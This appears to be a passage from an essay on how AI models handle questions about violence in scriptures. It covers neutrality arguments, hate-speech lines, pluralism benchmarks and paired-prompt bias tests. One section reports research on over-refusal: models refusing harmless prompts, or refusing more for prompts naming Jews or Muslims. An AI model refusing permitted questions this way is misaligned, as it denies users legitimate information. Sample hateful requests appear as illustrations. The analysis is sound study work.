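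The next argument is that reasonable people disagree about these questions because their whole worldviews differ. For example, two people may disagree about whether God was wrong to order the killing of the Amalekites. One believes that God gives life and may take it, while the other believes that human beings wrote the order and attributed it to God. They may agree about every verse in 1 Samuel, so more evidence from the text won't settle their disagreement. The philosopher John Rawls argued that free and reasonable people will go on disagreeing about worldviews, and that a state shouldn't base its fundamental laws on one of them. A company with hundreds of millions of people using its assistant has a similar reason not to pick a side, even though it isn't a state.

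A company may also lack the standing to judge a faith. OpenAI said in October 2026 that AI is not an arbiter of religious truth and that this role belongs to "individuals, religious leaders, and congregations", Christian Today reports. Unlike a Muslim who criticises how her mosque reads verse 9:5, OpenAI doesn't have to live with the result of its criticism, and it has a commercial interest in not offending potential subscribers.

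Finally, a verdict could feed hostility to a minority. If an assistant calls Islam violent, someone could post a screenshot, and Muslims who took no part in the conversation could suffer for it. A user who gets the facts without a verdict loses much less, since they can still form their own opinion. This is probably the best of the five arguments, because it applies even when the verdict is defensible.

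The argument from standing is the weakest. Historians and journalists judge religions they don't belong to, and non-Catholics can condemn the Inquisition. The argument from worldviews also has limits, because some people's worldviews permit killing heretics, and an assistant shouldn't be neutral about that. If a user asks whether Baruch Goldstein was wrong to kill 29 people at prayer, the assistant should say yes. People of almost every religion share that judgement, which is about an act and doesn't require a verdict on Judaism.

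### What silence costs

Most of these arguments give no reason to hide what a text contains. 1 Samuel 15 includes an order to kill infants whatever the reader's worldview, and an assistant needs no special standing to report this. People can use facts to stir up hostility too, but anyone can find Quran 9:5 in seconds. An assistant that refuses to discuss it mostly withholds the context, such as the offer of asylum in the next verse.

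A user who gets no answer may also turn to a worse source. A student might go to a library, or might watch a video called "What they won't tell you about Islam". Li and colleagues cite research in which people found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than informative ones, but this doesn't show where people go next. The objection is plausible, and researchers could test it by tracking which sources people use after a refusal.

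Silence can also imply an answer. If someone asks a former employer whether a job applicant is honest and hears "I'd rather not comment", they will suspect the worst. Bayes' rule describes how much:

$$\frac{P(\text{dishonest}\mid\text{silence})}{P(\text{honest}\mid\text{silence})}=\frac{P(\text{silence}\mid\text{dishonest})}{P(\text{silence}\mid\text{honest})}\times\frac{P(\text{dishonest})}{P(\text{honest})}$$

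Suppose employers keep quiet about 80% of dishonest applicants and 20% of honest ones. If an applicant is equally likely to be honest or dishonest before we hear from the employer, silence makes the odds four to one that the applicant is dishonest. Silence is uninformative only if employers are equally likely to keep quiet about honest and dishonest applicants.

If an assistant readily calls the *Dhammapada* peaceful but won't discuss the Quran, users may infer that it thinks less well of the Quran, so selective avoidance is itself a judgement. Treating all scriptures alike solves only part of this problem, because most users see a single reply and have to guess how the assistant treats other books. Adding "I don't give overall verdicts on any scripture" would help, provided that this is true.

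### Do assistants refuse too much?

Over-refusal means rejecting a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. Questions about scripture often contain words that make them look harmful too. For example, "Why does the Quran tell Muslims to kill idolaters?" contains a violent verb and names a religious group.

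Researchers have measured how often models refuse safe prompts for several years. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) describes two of the older tests. XSTest, from 2024, had 250 handwritten safe prompts, and its makers found that models often refused because of particular words. OR-Bench, from 2025, expanded this kind of test to 80,000 prompts. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, all now old, handled 92% to 94% of XSTest prompts properly. By September 2026, such refusals had nearly disappeared from these tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 7,664 prompts from ten test collections, and describes the classic over-refusal tests as "close to saturated", meaning that models have little room left to improve on them.

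So assistants mostly no longer refuse a question just because it contains the word "kill". But that study counted a reply as a refusal only when two model judges both classified it as one, so it might well not have counted "This is a complex topic with many viewpoints".

Refusals can also return in new settings. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* found that small models, of the kind organisations run on their own computers, refused more often when the prompt described a legal setting. It also cites a cybersecurity study in which a model refused more often when told that the user had permission. A school that installs a small model therefore shouldn't assume that telling it that it is helping with religious studies will reduce refusals.

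The refusals can also depend on which group a prompt names. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, inserted the names of 41 groups in turn into 800 requests for hateful writing, such as a blog post calling the group unworthy of education. Ten were religious groups, counting atheists. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 all refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims and least often when it was Taoists. Atheists and Christians were repeatedly among the three groups with the fewest refusals.

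With 800 prompts for each group, a gap of more than about five percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. The automatic sorting of replies identified full refusals very accurately but was poor at telling partial refusals from compliance, so the figures for full refusals are the most reliable.

A good assistant would have refused all of these requests, so the models protected Taoists and Christians too little, rather than Jews and Muslims too much. This finding concerns models from 2024 and people asking in bad faith, but it could also matter for sincere questions. If the word "Muslims" helped to trigger the refusals, a Muslim student's harmless question might trigger one too. That would fit the older experiment, described by Wingate and colleagues, in which Llama and Mistral models refused more often when the subject was Judaism or Islam.

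### Criticising a doctrine and attacking its believers

An assistant shouldn't write hateful posts about Muslims, but it must still be able to discuss what is wrong with a verse. Human rights law offers a workable way to separate the two. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors a treaty on civil and political rights, said in General Comment 34 (2011) that states may not punish criticism of religious leaders or commentary on religious doctrine. Nor may their laws favour one religion over another, or believers over non-believers. The exception is advocacy of hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. The committee therefore rejected nearly all blasphemy laws, a position that Cox (2020), in *Justifying Blasphemy Laws*, calls widely shared.

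The UN human rights office brought experts together in Morocco in 2012. The resulting *Rabat Plan of Action* (OHCHR, 2013) says that freedom of religion doesn't include a right to a religion that is "free from criticism or ridicule". The office's introduction to the plan explains that restrictions on speech should protect people who hold beliefs, not the beliefs themselves. *Choose human rights, not blasphemy laws* (Humanists UK, 2024) quotes a report by the UN Secretary-General that makes the same distinction.

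The plan sets a high bar for making speech a crime. It asks courts to consider six things:

1. the social and political context
2. the speaker's standing with the audience
3. whether the speaker intended to incite hatred
4. the content and form of the speech
5. how many people it reached
6. how likely it was to lead to actual harm, and how soon

These rules limit what governments may punish, but a company can decline to produce writing that is legal. The test is also hard to apply to an assistant, which reaches a very large audience through separate private conversations and seldom knows what a user intends. The plan's advice to journalists fits assistants better. It suggests that journalists report facts in context, watch for negative stereotypes, avoid mentioning someone's religion unnecessarily when this could promote intolerance, and let members of the communities concerned speak. Journalists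 can follow all of this advice and still write about a cruel law.

An assistant can check whether a sentence is about a rule or about people. "The Quran prescribes a hundred lashes for adultery, and that is cruel" criticises a rule, while "Muslims are cruel" attacks people. "Nobody who believes in that book should hold public office" is harder to classify because it looks like criticism of a book but would bar every believer from office, including those who think the rule no longer applies. Courts might not consider it incitement, but an assistant should treat it as an attack on people because it calls for discrimination against them.

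Some believers will answer that an insult to their scripture is an insult to them. An assistant can choose its words carefully for this reason. But if hurt feelings were enough to rule out a criticism, the communities that took offence most easily would be the most protected from criticism.

### Four requests

An assistant should agree to summarise the violent verses in the Quran, because the request is about a text and the user can check every item. A good summary would separate commands from stories and quote verse 9:5 in full. It doesn't need a lecture on how peaceful Islam is. If the same request about the Bible produces a plain list, adding a lecture for the Quran implies that Islam needs defending.

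If a user asks for an essay arguing that the Book of Joshua glorifies genocide, the assistant should write it. The essay is criticism of a scripture, and a one-sided essay written on request isn't the assistant's own verdict, just as a debating coach can help a student argue a case without believing it. Any quotations should be real. If the user also asks for a paragraph on why Jews can't be trusted, the assistant can leave that out, say so, and write the rest.

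An assistant is right to decline when a user asks, "One word only: is Islam violent?" Either "yes" or "no" would be an unqualified generalization about a tradition with more than a billion followers, and could easily be shared as a screenshot. But the assistant should still give an explanation and some facts: "I can't answer that fairly in one word, and I'd say the same about Christianity. The Quran contains orders to fight and kill. Muslims disagree about whether those orders still apply, and the vast majority of Muslims never attack anyone." The user may be annoyed, but giving in to please them would be sycophancy. If they instead ask for a one-word answer on whether the Quran ever orders killing, the assistant should say "yes".

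The question "Why are Muslims such savages?" assumes an insult, so no answer to it could be true. Li and colleagues found that models gave moral reasons for 70% of their refusals, but showed concern for the user in only 8% of their refusals of hateful requests. Apologies appeared in over 90% of refusals by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models of early 2024, but in 4% or less by early 2026. An assistant needn't apologise for rejecting a slur, but a lecture may not help someone who has just watched news of a bombing. The assistant could reply: "They aren't. If you're asking because of a particular attack, I can tell you what investigators know about who did it and why."

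## Does setting out several perspectives give a fair answer?

An assistant that withholds its verdict on a scripture still has to put something in the reply. Under a balanced-perspectives policy it reports other people's verdicts, in four steps:

1. Choose which positions to include.
2. State each position as the people who hold it would.
3. Give the evidence for each.
4. Leave the verdict to the user.

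If a user asks whether the Bhagavad Gita glorifies war, an assistant might answer: "Readers disagree. Tilak, a nationalist leader, took Krishna's call to battle literally and used it to defend a king who had killed an enemy general. Gandhi thought the battle stood for a struggle inside each person, though he admitted that the literal text permits war. Others think Krishna is telling one warrior to do his duty, not praising war in general. Critics answer that a god who talks a reluctant man into battle makes war look holy."

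Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) offers a useful standard for the second step, asking Claude to describe each side's views in a way that side would recognise and support. The first step is harder. An assistant that included only Gandhi and the critics could carry out the other three steps perfectly and still mislead the user about what Hindus think.

### Overton pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) formally defines a version of the policy of setting out several perspectives. It counts an answer as correct if somebody can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority of people from all backgrounds accept it. A question with no correct answer may still have several reasonable ones. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree"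 with it. The paper calls the set of all reasonable answers the Overton window, borrowing political scientists' term for the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. A reply is Overton-pluralistic if it contains the whole set.

An assistant has to check whether a question has a correct answer before setting out several perspectives. It should answer yes when asked whether 1 Samuel 15 contains an order to kill infants, but it can present a range of views on whether the order was wrong.

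The second half of the definition causes trouble, because a belief can enter the window through popularity alone, however weak the evidence for it. It also matters whose popularity counts. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, recruited 1,208 Americans to measure how much of the window current models covered. Participants wrote down their own views on questions such as gun control and voted on one another's statements, and the researchers grouped people who voted alike. A reply covered a viewpoint if the group holding it gave the reply an average of at least 4 out of 5 for representing them. The score for a reply is then

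$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{viewpoints covered}}{\text{viewpoints in the window}}$$

Eight models from 2024 and 2025 had an average viewpoint coverage score of 0.39 across 60 questions, so a typical reply left out more than half of the viewpoints. The score rose only to 0.69 when a viewpoint counted as covered if any of the eight models included it.

This method would work badly for a question about the Quran. About 60 people answered each question, since each participant answered three. Muslims are roughly 1% of American adults, so on average fewer than one of those 60 would be Muslim. The window would consist of what other Americans think about Islam, and a model could score 1.0 without mentioning any Muslim interpretation of verse 9:5.

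A better test, which apparently nobody has run, would ask Muslims from several countries and schools whether a reply covers the readings they hold. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, reviewed 70 works and found four that studied Overton pluralism against the views of a defined group of real people. All four used a general population rather than a country or a subgroup such as the followers of one religion.

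Training can affect how many viewpoints a reply covers. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that ordinary training already moves models towards longer replies that combine several of the answers an untrained model would have given separately. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models specifically to cover more viewpoints, rewarding replies for matching more of those on a reference list and for not repeating themselves. After this training, a model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 47 out of 100 on their test, compared with 27 when they only instructed it to give several views. A model had written the viewpoints on the list, and people had reviewed them. But if such a list left out Shia readings of a verse, the model being trained would get no reward for including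 them.

### What the policy gets right

A user who gets several positions with their evidence can weigh them, and may find that the dispute is about something other than what they expected. Someone who believes that all Muslims read verse 9:5 of the Quran as a command that still applies, or that none do, learns that Muslim scholars have argued about it for over a thousand years. They wouldn't learn this from a verdict alone, even a sensible one.

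People on opposite sides of an issue also tend to accept such answers. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 7,434 Americans gave their positions on divisive political issues and rated replies from AI models. The balanced replies had one short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about reasonable disagreement. On a scale from 0 to 1, their approval averaged 0.68 among people on the more conservative side of each issue and 0.69 among those on the more liberal side. One-sided replies scored about 0.75 with the side they favoured and less than 0.5 with the other, so people approved of balanced replies only slightly less than replies that favoured their own side.

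Approval of the balanced reply dropped more on some issues than on average. On abortion, conservatives' approval of it was 26% lower than their approval of a reply that took their side. Stray and colleagues attribute such drops to people's dislike of seeing the other side included at all. Abortion is probably the issue in the study closest to religious conviction, so a devout reader may dislike a balanced answer about scripture more than the averages suggest. Approval also doesn't show that a reply is accurate, since Christians and atheists could both be happy with one that misdescribes Hinduism.

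However, when Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with an earlier study of perceived political slant, they found that models covering more viewpoints tended to seem more slanted. The correlation (−0.41) comes from only seven models, though, and with so few, one that size often arises by chance.

### How balance goes wrong

Newspaper coverage of climate science is the usual example of **false balance**. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to global warming and the view that natural changes explained it. Most climate scientists accepted the first view for much of that period. Many of the reporters were following a professional rule that a fair story quotes both sides, so they gave readers a false idea of what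 scientists thought without necessarily lying or taking sides.

An assistant can make the same mistake if a user asks whether the Bible ever orders anyone to kill children. It might reply, "Critics say that it does. Believers answer that the Bible is a message of love and justice. There are strong arguments on both sides." The correct answer is yes, because 1 Samuel 15 contains such an order, and believers and critics can both read it there. The reply attributed to believers doesn't contradict the critics' claim.

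Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a model could state how much support each answer has. That helps, provided the model distinguishes how many people hold a view from how strong the evidence for it is. The number of Muslims who hold a reading matters if the question is what Muslims believe, but it is poor evidence of what an audience in seventh-century Arabia understood.

People also complain of false balance when they are simply certain they are right. One participant in the study by Stray and colleagues objected to a balanced reply about school vouchers, saying that there weren't two sides and the other people were wrong. Measurements could settle the question in climate coverage, but they can't settle whether God may order a massacre, so giving both sides of that dispute isn't false balance, however certain either side feels.

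An assistant can also choose **unrepresentative spokesmen**, as in this reply: "Muslims disagree about verse 9:5. Osama bin Laden quoted it when he declared war on the United States. Others say that Islam means peace." Each statement is true, but the reply illustrates one side with a famous man's declaration of war and the other with an anonymous slogan, leaving out the argument about broken treaties. It also doesn't say that bin Laden's view of jihad was an extreme minority opinion.

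Poole-Dayan and colleagues' second scoring method weights each viewpoint by the number of participants who hold it. They found six viewpoints on gun control. A reply that covered only two, one held by 61% of participants and the other by 5%, would score 0.66 by this method, but 2/6, or 0.33, if every viewpoint counted equally. Equal weighting rewards a developer as much for adding a fringe view as for adding the majority's. But if views are weighted by numbers, developers can leave out small groups with little loss of score, including groups such as the Bahá'ís that are small everywhere.

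Neither rule suits every question. An assistant needs bin Laden's views to explain why al-Qaeda attacked civilians, but not to describe what most Muslims think of jihad. When it includes a rare view, it should say the view is rare, even if the view is attractive. A reply that presents a reformist professor as the voice of Islam is as unrepresentative as one that presents bin Laden that way, and harder to notice because it doesn't alarm readers.

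Another reply **divides everyone into defenders and critics**: "Defenders of Judaism say that the command to destroy Amalek is symbolic. Critics call it genocide." This implies that all Jews defend the command and that only outsiders object to it on moral grounds. But one medieval rabbi attacked Maimonides for softening the command, and a modern religious academy in Israel admits that the command looks like genocide. An assistant can avoid this problem by grouping people by how they read the passage rather than by whether they like the religion. Some groups will then contain both believers and sceptics.

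If a user asks why Buddhist monks in Myanmar supported violence against the Rohingya, an assistant may deflect to another religion by saying, "Every religion has been used to justify violence. Christians launched the Crusades, for example." The user learns nothing about Myanmar. The comparison would be relevant if the user had asked for one or claimed that only Buddhists do such things. A simple check is to delete the sentence about the other religion and see whether the rest still answers the question, which it doesn't here.

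Finally, a reply can **imply a verdict through its order, length or adjectives**. One reply might read, "Hostile critics seize on the order to kill polytheists. Respected scholars have patiently explained that it concerned tribes that broke a treaty." Another might read, "Apologists insist that the verse concerned tribes that broke a treaty. But the text plainly orders believers to kill polytheists." Both report the same dispute and neither states a verdict, but few readers would miss which side each one favours. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) notes that style can amplify a slant even when every fact is correct.

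Plain verbs such as "say" and "argue" remove much of this. Giving each position equal length is a worse rule. An assistant can quote an order to kill in one sentence but may need four to explain which tribes had broken which treaty. Cutting those four to one would make the second position look weaker than it is.

### Testing with paired prompts

Paired prompts can expose these faults. A tester gives a model the same request twice with only the side or religion changed.

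Anthropic used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. One prompt in a pair might ask for an essay supporting the Democrats' healthcare policy and the other for an essay supporting the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then scored the two replies for even-handedness, meaning similar depth, engagement and evidence for both requests. It also scored whether the replies acknowledged opposing views and whether the model refused.

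The even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, but only in 46% of replies. This isn't necessarily a fault, since someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want the other side in it. In Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), newer Claude models scored 95% and 96%. Scores that close to the maximum can't distinguish good models from slightly better ones.

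The comparison between companies is also rough. Anthropic tested Claude with its usual standing instructions, which tell it to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without any. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the models being tested. When GPT-5 acted as judge instead, it agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of pairs, more than the 85% agreement between human judges in a similar exercise. But Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but hadn't done what the user asked. Such a judge might give full marks to an assistant that wrote an essay on violence in the Bible but only a few courteous remarks about the Quran.

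OpenAI's evaluation of October 2025 varied the tone as well as the side. It had about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics in five versions each: charged liberal, neutral liberal, neutral, neutral conservative and charged conservative. The judge, a version of GPT-5, looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's anger
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
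- covering one side and neglecting others
- refusing without good reason

Scores ran from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning less bias. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. These scores are hard to judge because even the answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity didn't score zero. The more useful result is that bias was slight when the prompt was calm and moderate when it was emotionally charged, with charged liberal prompts having more effect than charged conservative ones. OpenAI concentrated on American English, left out replies that used web search, and tested only its own models.

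OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies showed political bias. That figure is low partly because most conversations aren't about politics. Religious requests make up about 0.4% of messages, so if one reply in 10,000 showed religious bias, the rate among replies about religion could be one in 40.

Stray and colleagues criticise both companies for reducing everything to liberals against conservatives and for relying on models as judges. They also call the tests proprietary and opaque. That seems unfair to Anthropic, which published its prompts and its instructions to the judge model.

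For religion, Anthropic's design would need two kinds of pairs. In the first, the two essays would take opposite sides on the same scripture, such as one arguing that the Quran encourages violence and one arguing that it encourages peace. In the second, they would argue the same side about different scriptures. An assistant could pass the first kind for every religion by treating both sides equally, but fail the second by writing careful essays about the Bible and careless ones about the *Mahavamsa*. Israelsen and colleagues used a paired design for conversion advice, but not for questions about violence.

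OpenAI's five versions of a prompt would also work for questions about scripture. The charged hostile version might be "Why does anyone pretend the Quran isn't a manual for terrorists?", the neutral one "What does the Quran teach about fighting?", and the charged devout one "Why do bigots keep lying about the holy Quran?" The replies could reasonably differ in tone, but they should give the same facts about verse 9:5. They may not, since *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models covered fewer viewpoints once a user had revealed a belief.

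A single scale from hostile to devout describes views of religion poorly, though. A Shia Muslim who rejects Sunni hadith, an ex-Muslim and a Hindu nationalist may all criticise Islamic teachings for unrelated reasons. Testers would have to write prompts for each of them.

Developers don't seem to have made such tests routine. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the Claude models it released in September lists an evaluation of political even-handedness but no equivalent for religion. It also lists a general bias benchmark with questions about religious stereotypes, but those are multiple-choice and don't show how a model would discuss a scripture.

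### What does equal treatment require?

Paired prompts show that two replies differ, but not whether they should. The Aztecs sacrificed people to keep the Sun moving. Jainism, an Indian religion, makes non-violence its first vow, and some Jain monks sweep the ground in front of them to avoid stepping on insects. Suppose a user asks about each tradition, "Was killing people part of this religion?"

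If equal treatment meant reaching the same conclusion, the assistant would have to say something like "Like all traditions, it has both peaceful and violent sides" about both Aztec religion and Jainism. A judge looking only for differences between the two replies would give them a perfect score. But the correct answers are yes for the Aztecs and no for the Jains, so the reply hides the main fact about each tradition and is especially unfair to the Jains.

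**The same tone** is a better requirement, but only for similar acts. An assistant shouldn't describe a mass killing as cheerfully as a vow of non-violence, but it should describe similar acts in similar words, whoever committed them. It shouldn't say that Aztec priests "butchered" their captives but that the Israelites "carried out a divine command" when they killed the people of Jericho. It could use "killed" for both. Unequal wording is easy to overlook with the Aztecs because their religion has few followers today who might complain.

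The most important requirement is to apply the same standard of evidence to every tradition. Andrés de Tapia, a Spanish conquistador, reported 136,000 skulls on a rack in the Aztec capital. Archaeologists have since excavated part of the rack and found over 600. The sacrifices were real, but Tapia's number is very doubtful, and he had a reason to make the people he had conquered look monstrous. An assistant that would question a hostile chronicler's figures about Muslims should question Tapia's too. It should also be as willing to look for evidence against the Jains' reputation for nonviolence. Kharavela, a king in ancient India who supported Jainism, boasted in an inscription of his military campaigns. That doesn't make Jainism a violent religion, just as bin Laden doesn't make Islam one, but an assistant that mentions violent followers of one religion should be ready to mention those of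 another.

Applying the same standard to every religion can still favour some of them. If the standard is what the scripture commands, the Aztecs are judged more leniently, because they had no single book comparable to the Quran or the Bible and their obligations were in rituals and calendars. If the standard is how many people a religion's followers have killed, large and old religions with armies will look worst. An assistant can reduce this problem by asking the same several questions about each tradition, such as what its authorities required, what its followers did and how they justified it, and by saying where evidence is missing.

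Testers can also avoid the problem of differing facts by making the facts up, as Tamarin did with General Lin. A tester could write one sermon that justifies a killing, attribute it to an unnamed imam, rabbi, pastor, Hindu priest or Buddhist monk, and ask a model whether the sermon encourages violence. Only the speaker's religion would change, so any consistent difference in the replies would need explaining. The explanation might still be innocent, for instance if a phrase meant something different in a mosque than in a church. Readers from each religion could check the sermon for such phrases before the test.

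## Can an assistant rely on what scholars agree on?

Testers can hold the facts constant by inventing a sermon. But users ask about real scriptures, so an assistant has to know which facts are settled. Under a policy of following scholarly consensus, it defers to the relevant specialists on this, which works well for some questions about violence and hardly at all for others.

### How much do scholars agree?

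| Question | Example | Agreement among scholars |
|---|---|---|
| What does the text contain? | In the Bhagavad Gita, Krishna urges Arjuna to fight | Nearly complete |
| Do believers read it differently? | Muslims disagree about whether Quran 9:5 still applies | Nearly complete |
| What happened? | Whether the Israelites conquered Canaan as the Book of Joshua tells it | Often strong, with gaps |
| Does religion make people violent? | Whether belief matters more than belonging | Divided |
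| Is the scripture good or bad? | Whether 1 Samuel deserves condemnation | None that counts as a research finding |

An assistant most needs to be careful with the third row, because scholars can agree strongly about the history of one city and weakly about the next. Most archaeologists identify Ai, which the Israelites burn in Joshua 8, with a mound called et-Tell. Excavators there found a large city that its people had abandoned around 2400 BCE, about a thousand years before any plausible date for Joshua. At Jericho, Kathleen Kenyon concluded in the 1950s that the walled city had fallen around 1550 BCE, which is also too early for most datings of the conquest. But Hazor, which Joshua also burns, did burn in the thirteenth century BCE, and its excavators disagree about whether Israelites did it.

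So an assistant can accurately say that most archaeologists doubt the conquest happened as told, but not that archaeology has disproved the Bible. Bryant Wood, one of the archaeologists who defend the Bible's account, puts Ai at a different site and dates Jericho's fall about 150 years later than Kenyon did. An assistant can mention his view if it also says that few archaeologists share it.

### Why don't the facts produce a verdict?

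Suppose a user wants to get from the text of 1 Samuel 15 to a judgement of the book. The argument might go like this:

1. God orders Saul to kill infants, and the narrator treats Saul's failure to obey fully as a fault.
2. A book that approves of killing infants deserves moral condemnation.
3. So 1 Samuel deserves moral condemnation.

Scholars of Hebrew can establish the first step, but the second is a moral premise that no manuscript or excavation could confirm. The philosopher David Hume complained in 1740 that writers move from what is the case to what ought to be the case without explaining how. A believer who thinks God may take any life he has given can accept the first step and reject the second without misreading the text.

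When the question is about the act, the assistant can take for granted that killing infants is wrong, because nearly everybody agrees. But the second step is about how to judge an ancient book, and people who are equally horrified by the act disagree about that. Some condemn the book. Others value it as a record of how people once imagined God, or think a few terrible chapters shouldn't decide the matter. Even if a survey found that 90% of Hebrew Bible scholars considered 1 Samuel immoral, that wouldn't settle the disagreement, because knowing Hebrew doesn't make anyone an authority on which standard to apply.

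### Whose scholarship counts?

Even where scholars agree, the answer can depend on which scholars an assistant consults. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2009 survey of philosophers, about 73% of respondents accepted or leaned towards atheism and 15% towards theism. Among specialists in the philosophy of religion, about 72% favoured theism. Perhaps the specialists know the arguments better, or perhaps believers are more likely to take up the subject. The results fit either explanation. An assistant that reported only one group's views would mislead its user.

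Scholars of religion have argued for decades about how far to trust believers' accounts of themselves. In *The Science of Religion and the Sociology of Knowledge* (1973), Ninian Smart, who founded the religious studies department at Lancaster University, proposed "methodological agnosticism", in which a scholar studying a religion assumes neither that its gods exist nor that they don't. Smart was answering the sociologist Peter Berger, who had recommended "methodological atheism", or treating religion as a human product for the purposes of research. On Smart's approach, a scholar can write that Krishna reveals his cosmic form to Arjuna and that Arjuna is terrified, and explain what the vision means to Hindus, without saying whether it was real.

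Being agnostic about gods suits an assistant well, but it doesn't settle whether to believe what people say about their own motives. Wilfred Cantwell Smith argued in 1959 that a statement about a religion isn't valid unless that religion's believers can recognise it as true. Bruce Lincoln, an American historian of religions, took almost the opposite view in "Theses on Method" (1996), a set of thirteen short propositions. One begins, "Reverence is a religious, and not a scholarly virtue." Lincoln wants historians to ask the same questions of a sacred text as of any other speech: who is speaking, to whom, and who gains if the audience believes it. In his view, scholars who let the people they study define the terms of the study become friends or advocates and stop being scholars.

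Lincoln's questions are useful for the *Mahavamsa*. In the story, monks tell a victorious king that most of his dead enemies mattered no more than animals. Monks also wrote the story, and the monasteries depended partly on royal gifts. An assistant using Smith's test might never raise the possibility of self-interest, since a devout reader could reject it.

In *Critics Not Caretakers* (2001), Russell McCutcheon argues that too many scholars act as caretakers, who restate believers' claims sympathetically and assure the public that religion is a good thing. He wants scholars to be critics, who explain how people use such claims to gain authority over one another. An assistant that says "true Islam is peaceful" acts as a caretaker. McCutcheon's argument doesn't support saying "true Islam is violent" either, because anyone who says that also claims to know which Muslims are the real ones.

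Scholars trained within a tradition have a good reply to all this. A mufti (a jurist who issues opinions on Islamic law) may know legal texts that most university historians have never opened, and many people are both insiders and academics. Outsiders have interests too. Lincoln's question about who gains applies as much to British officials in eighteenth-century India as to the monks. The officials wanted a written code to apply to Hindus, and many historians think they gave the *Laws of Manu* more authority in court than it had before.

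An assistant can rely on jurists for what their school requires and on historians for where a rule came from. Deciding whom to rely on is harder when both groups claim authority on the same question, such as what the first Muslims understood by jihad.

### What public schools do

Public school teachers had this problem long before chatbots existed. In 1956, Pennsylvania law required public schools to hold a reading of at least ten Bible verses every morning, without comment. Ellery Schempp, a sixteen-year-old student, protested by silently reading the Quran instead. His family sued, and in *Abington School District v. Schempp* (1963) the US Supreme Court ruled 8-1 that the readings were unconstitutional. The court still allowed study of the Bible "when presented objectively as part of a secular program of education". In a separate opinion, Justice Arthur Goldberg distinguished teaching *about*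 religion from the teaching *of* religion.

The American Academy of Religion, the main association of scholars in the field, turned this distinction into advice for teachers in 2010. Its guidelines start from the premises that religions are internally diverse, change over time, and are embedded in culture. A teacher who accepts that religions are internally diverse won't tell a class that "Islam says" polytheists must be killed or that "Islam says" they must not be. The Toledo Guiding Principles (2007), from the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, call for teaching that is "fair, accurate and based on sound scholarship". They also recommend including religious communities in advisory bodies, where insiders can comment on the teaching but not veto it.

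These documents help an assistant describe a religion, but they help much less when a pupil asks, "So is the Quran a bad book?" Schools also have a special reason for restraint, because the state pays the teacher and the children have to attend, whereas an adult chooses to ask an assistant for a judgement.

### Answering from the consensus of believers

The Gospel Coalition, whose AI Christian Benchmark compared seven assistants, wants developers to rely on believers rather than scholars. It recommends that assistants answer questions about each religion from "the consensus of its adherents" and then ask whether the user wanted another tradition's perspective. A question about the Quran would get a Muslim answer, and a question about the Gita would get a Hindu one. The organisation thinks this would respect the religion and serve the user better than a survey of all sides.

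Its benchmark used seven questions that people had often typed into Google. They asked who Jesus was, whether he really lived, whether he rose from the dead, what the gospel is, whether the Bible can be trusted, whether God exists, and why he would let people suffer.

The testers put these to the free versions of seven popular platforms with no other context. Seven Christian scholars edited the grading instructions and scored the answers by hand. A score of 65 or more meant an answer broadly fitted the Nicene Creed, a fourth-century statement of belief that most churches accept. A score of 80 or more meant it reflected the organisation's own founding documents and historic Protestant creeds.

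DeepSeek R1 came first and Perplexity a close second, with no score below 61 on any question. Llama came last on six of the seven questions. The average across platforms reached 66 for "What is the gospel?" and didn't exceed 57 for anything else. The testers say every platform could have scored 100 if the user had asked for an answer consistent with the Nicene Creed. The benchmark therefore measures what assistants do by default and is weak evidence of how much they know. Religion Unplugged's *Human Influence Can Shape AI Responses to Theological Questions* relays the advice to name a creed in the prompt.

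Sorting the platforms into groups was less exact than the scores suggest. The full report lists two platforms that guide people towards Christianity, three that guide them away from it and two that give all sides. Slides for the G20 Interfaith Forum also list two that guide people towards Christianity, but only two that guide them away and three that give all sides. Claude probably accounts for the difference, since the full report describes its answers as a less thorough, more hedged version of the all-sides approach.

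Some of the organisation's complaints are fair. Llama began most of its answers to "Was Jesus a real person?" by calling the matter "a topic of ongoing debate among scholars and historians". This was false balance, because almost all historians of the period accept that Jesus existed. A policy of following scholarly consensus would have corrected it just as well as a Christian policy.

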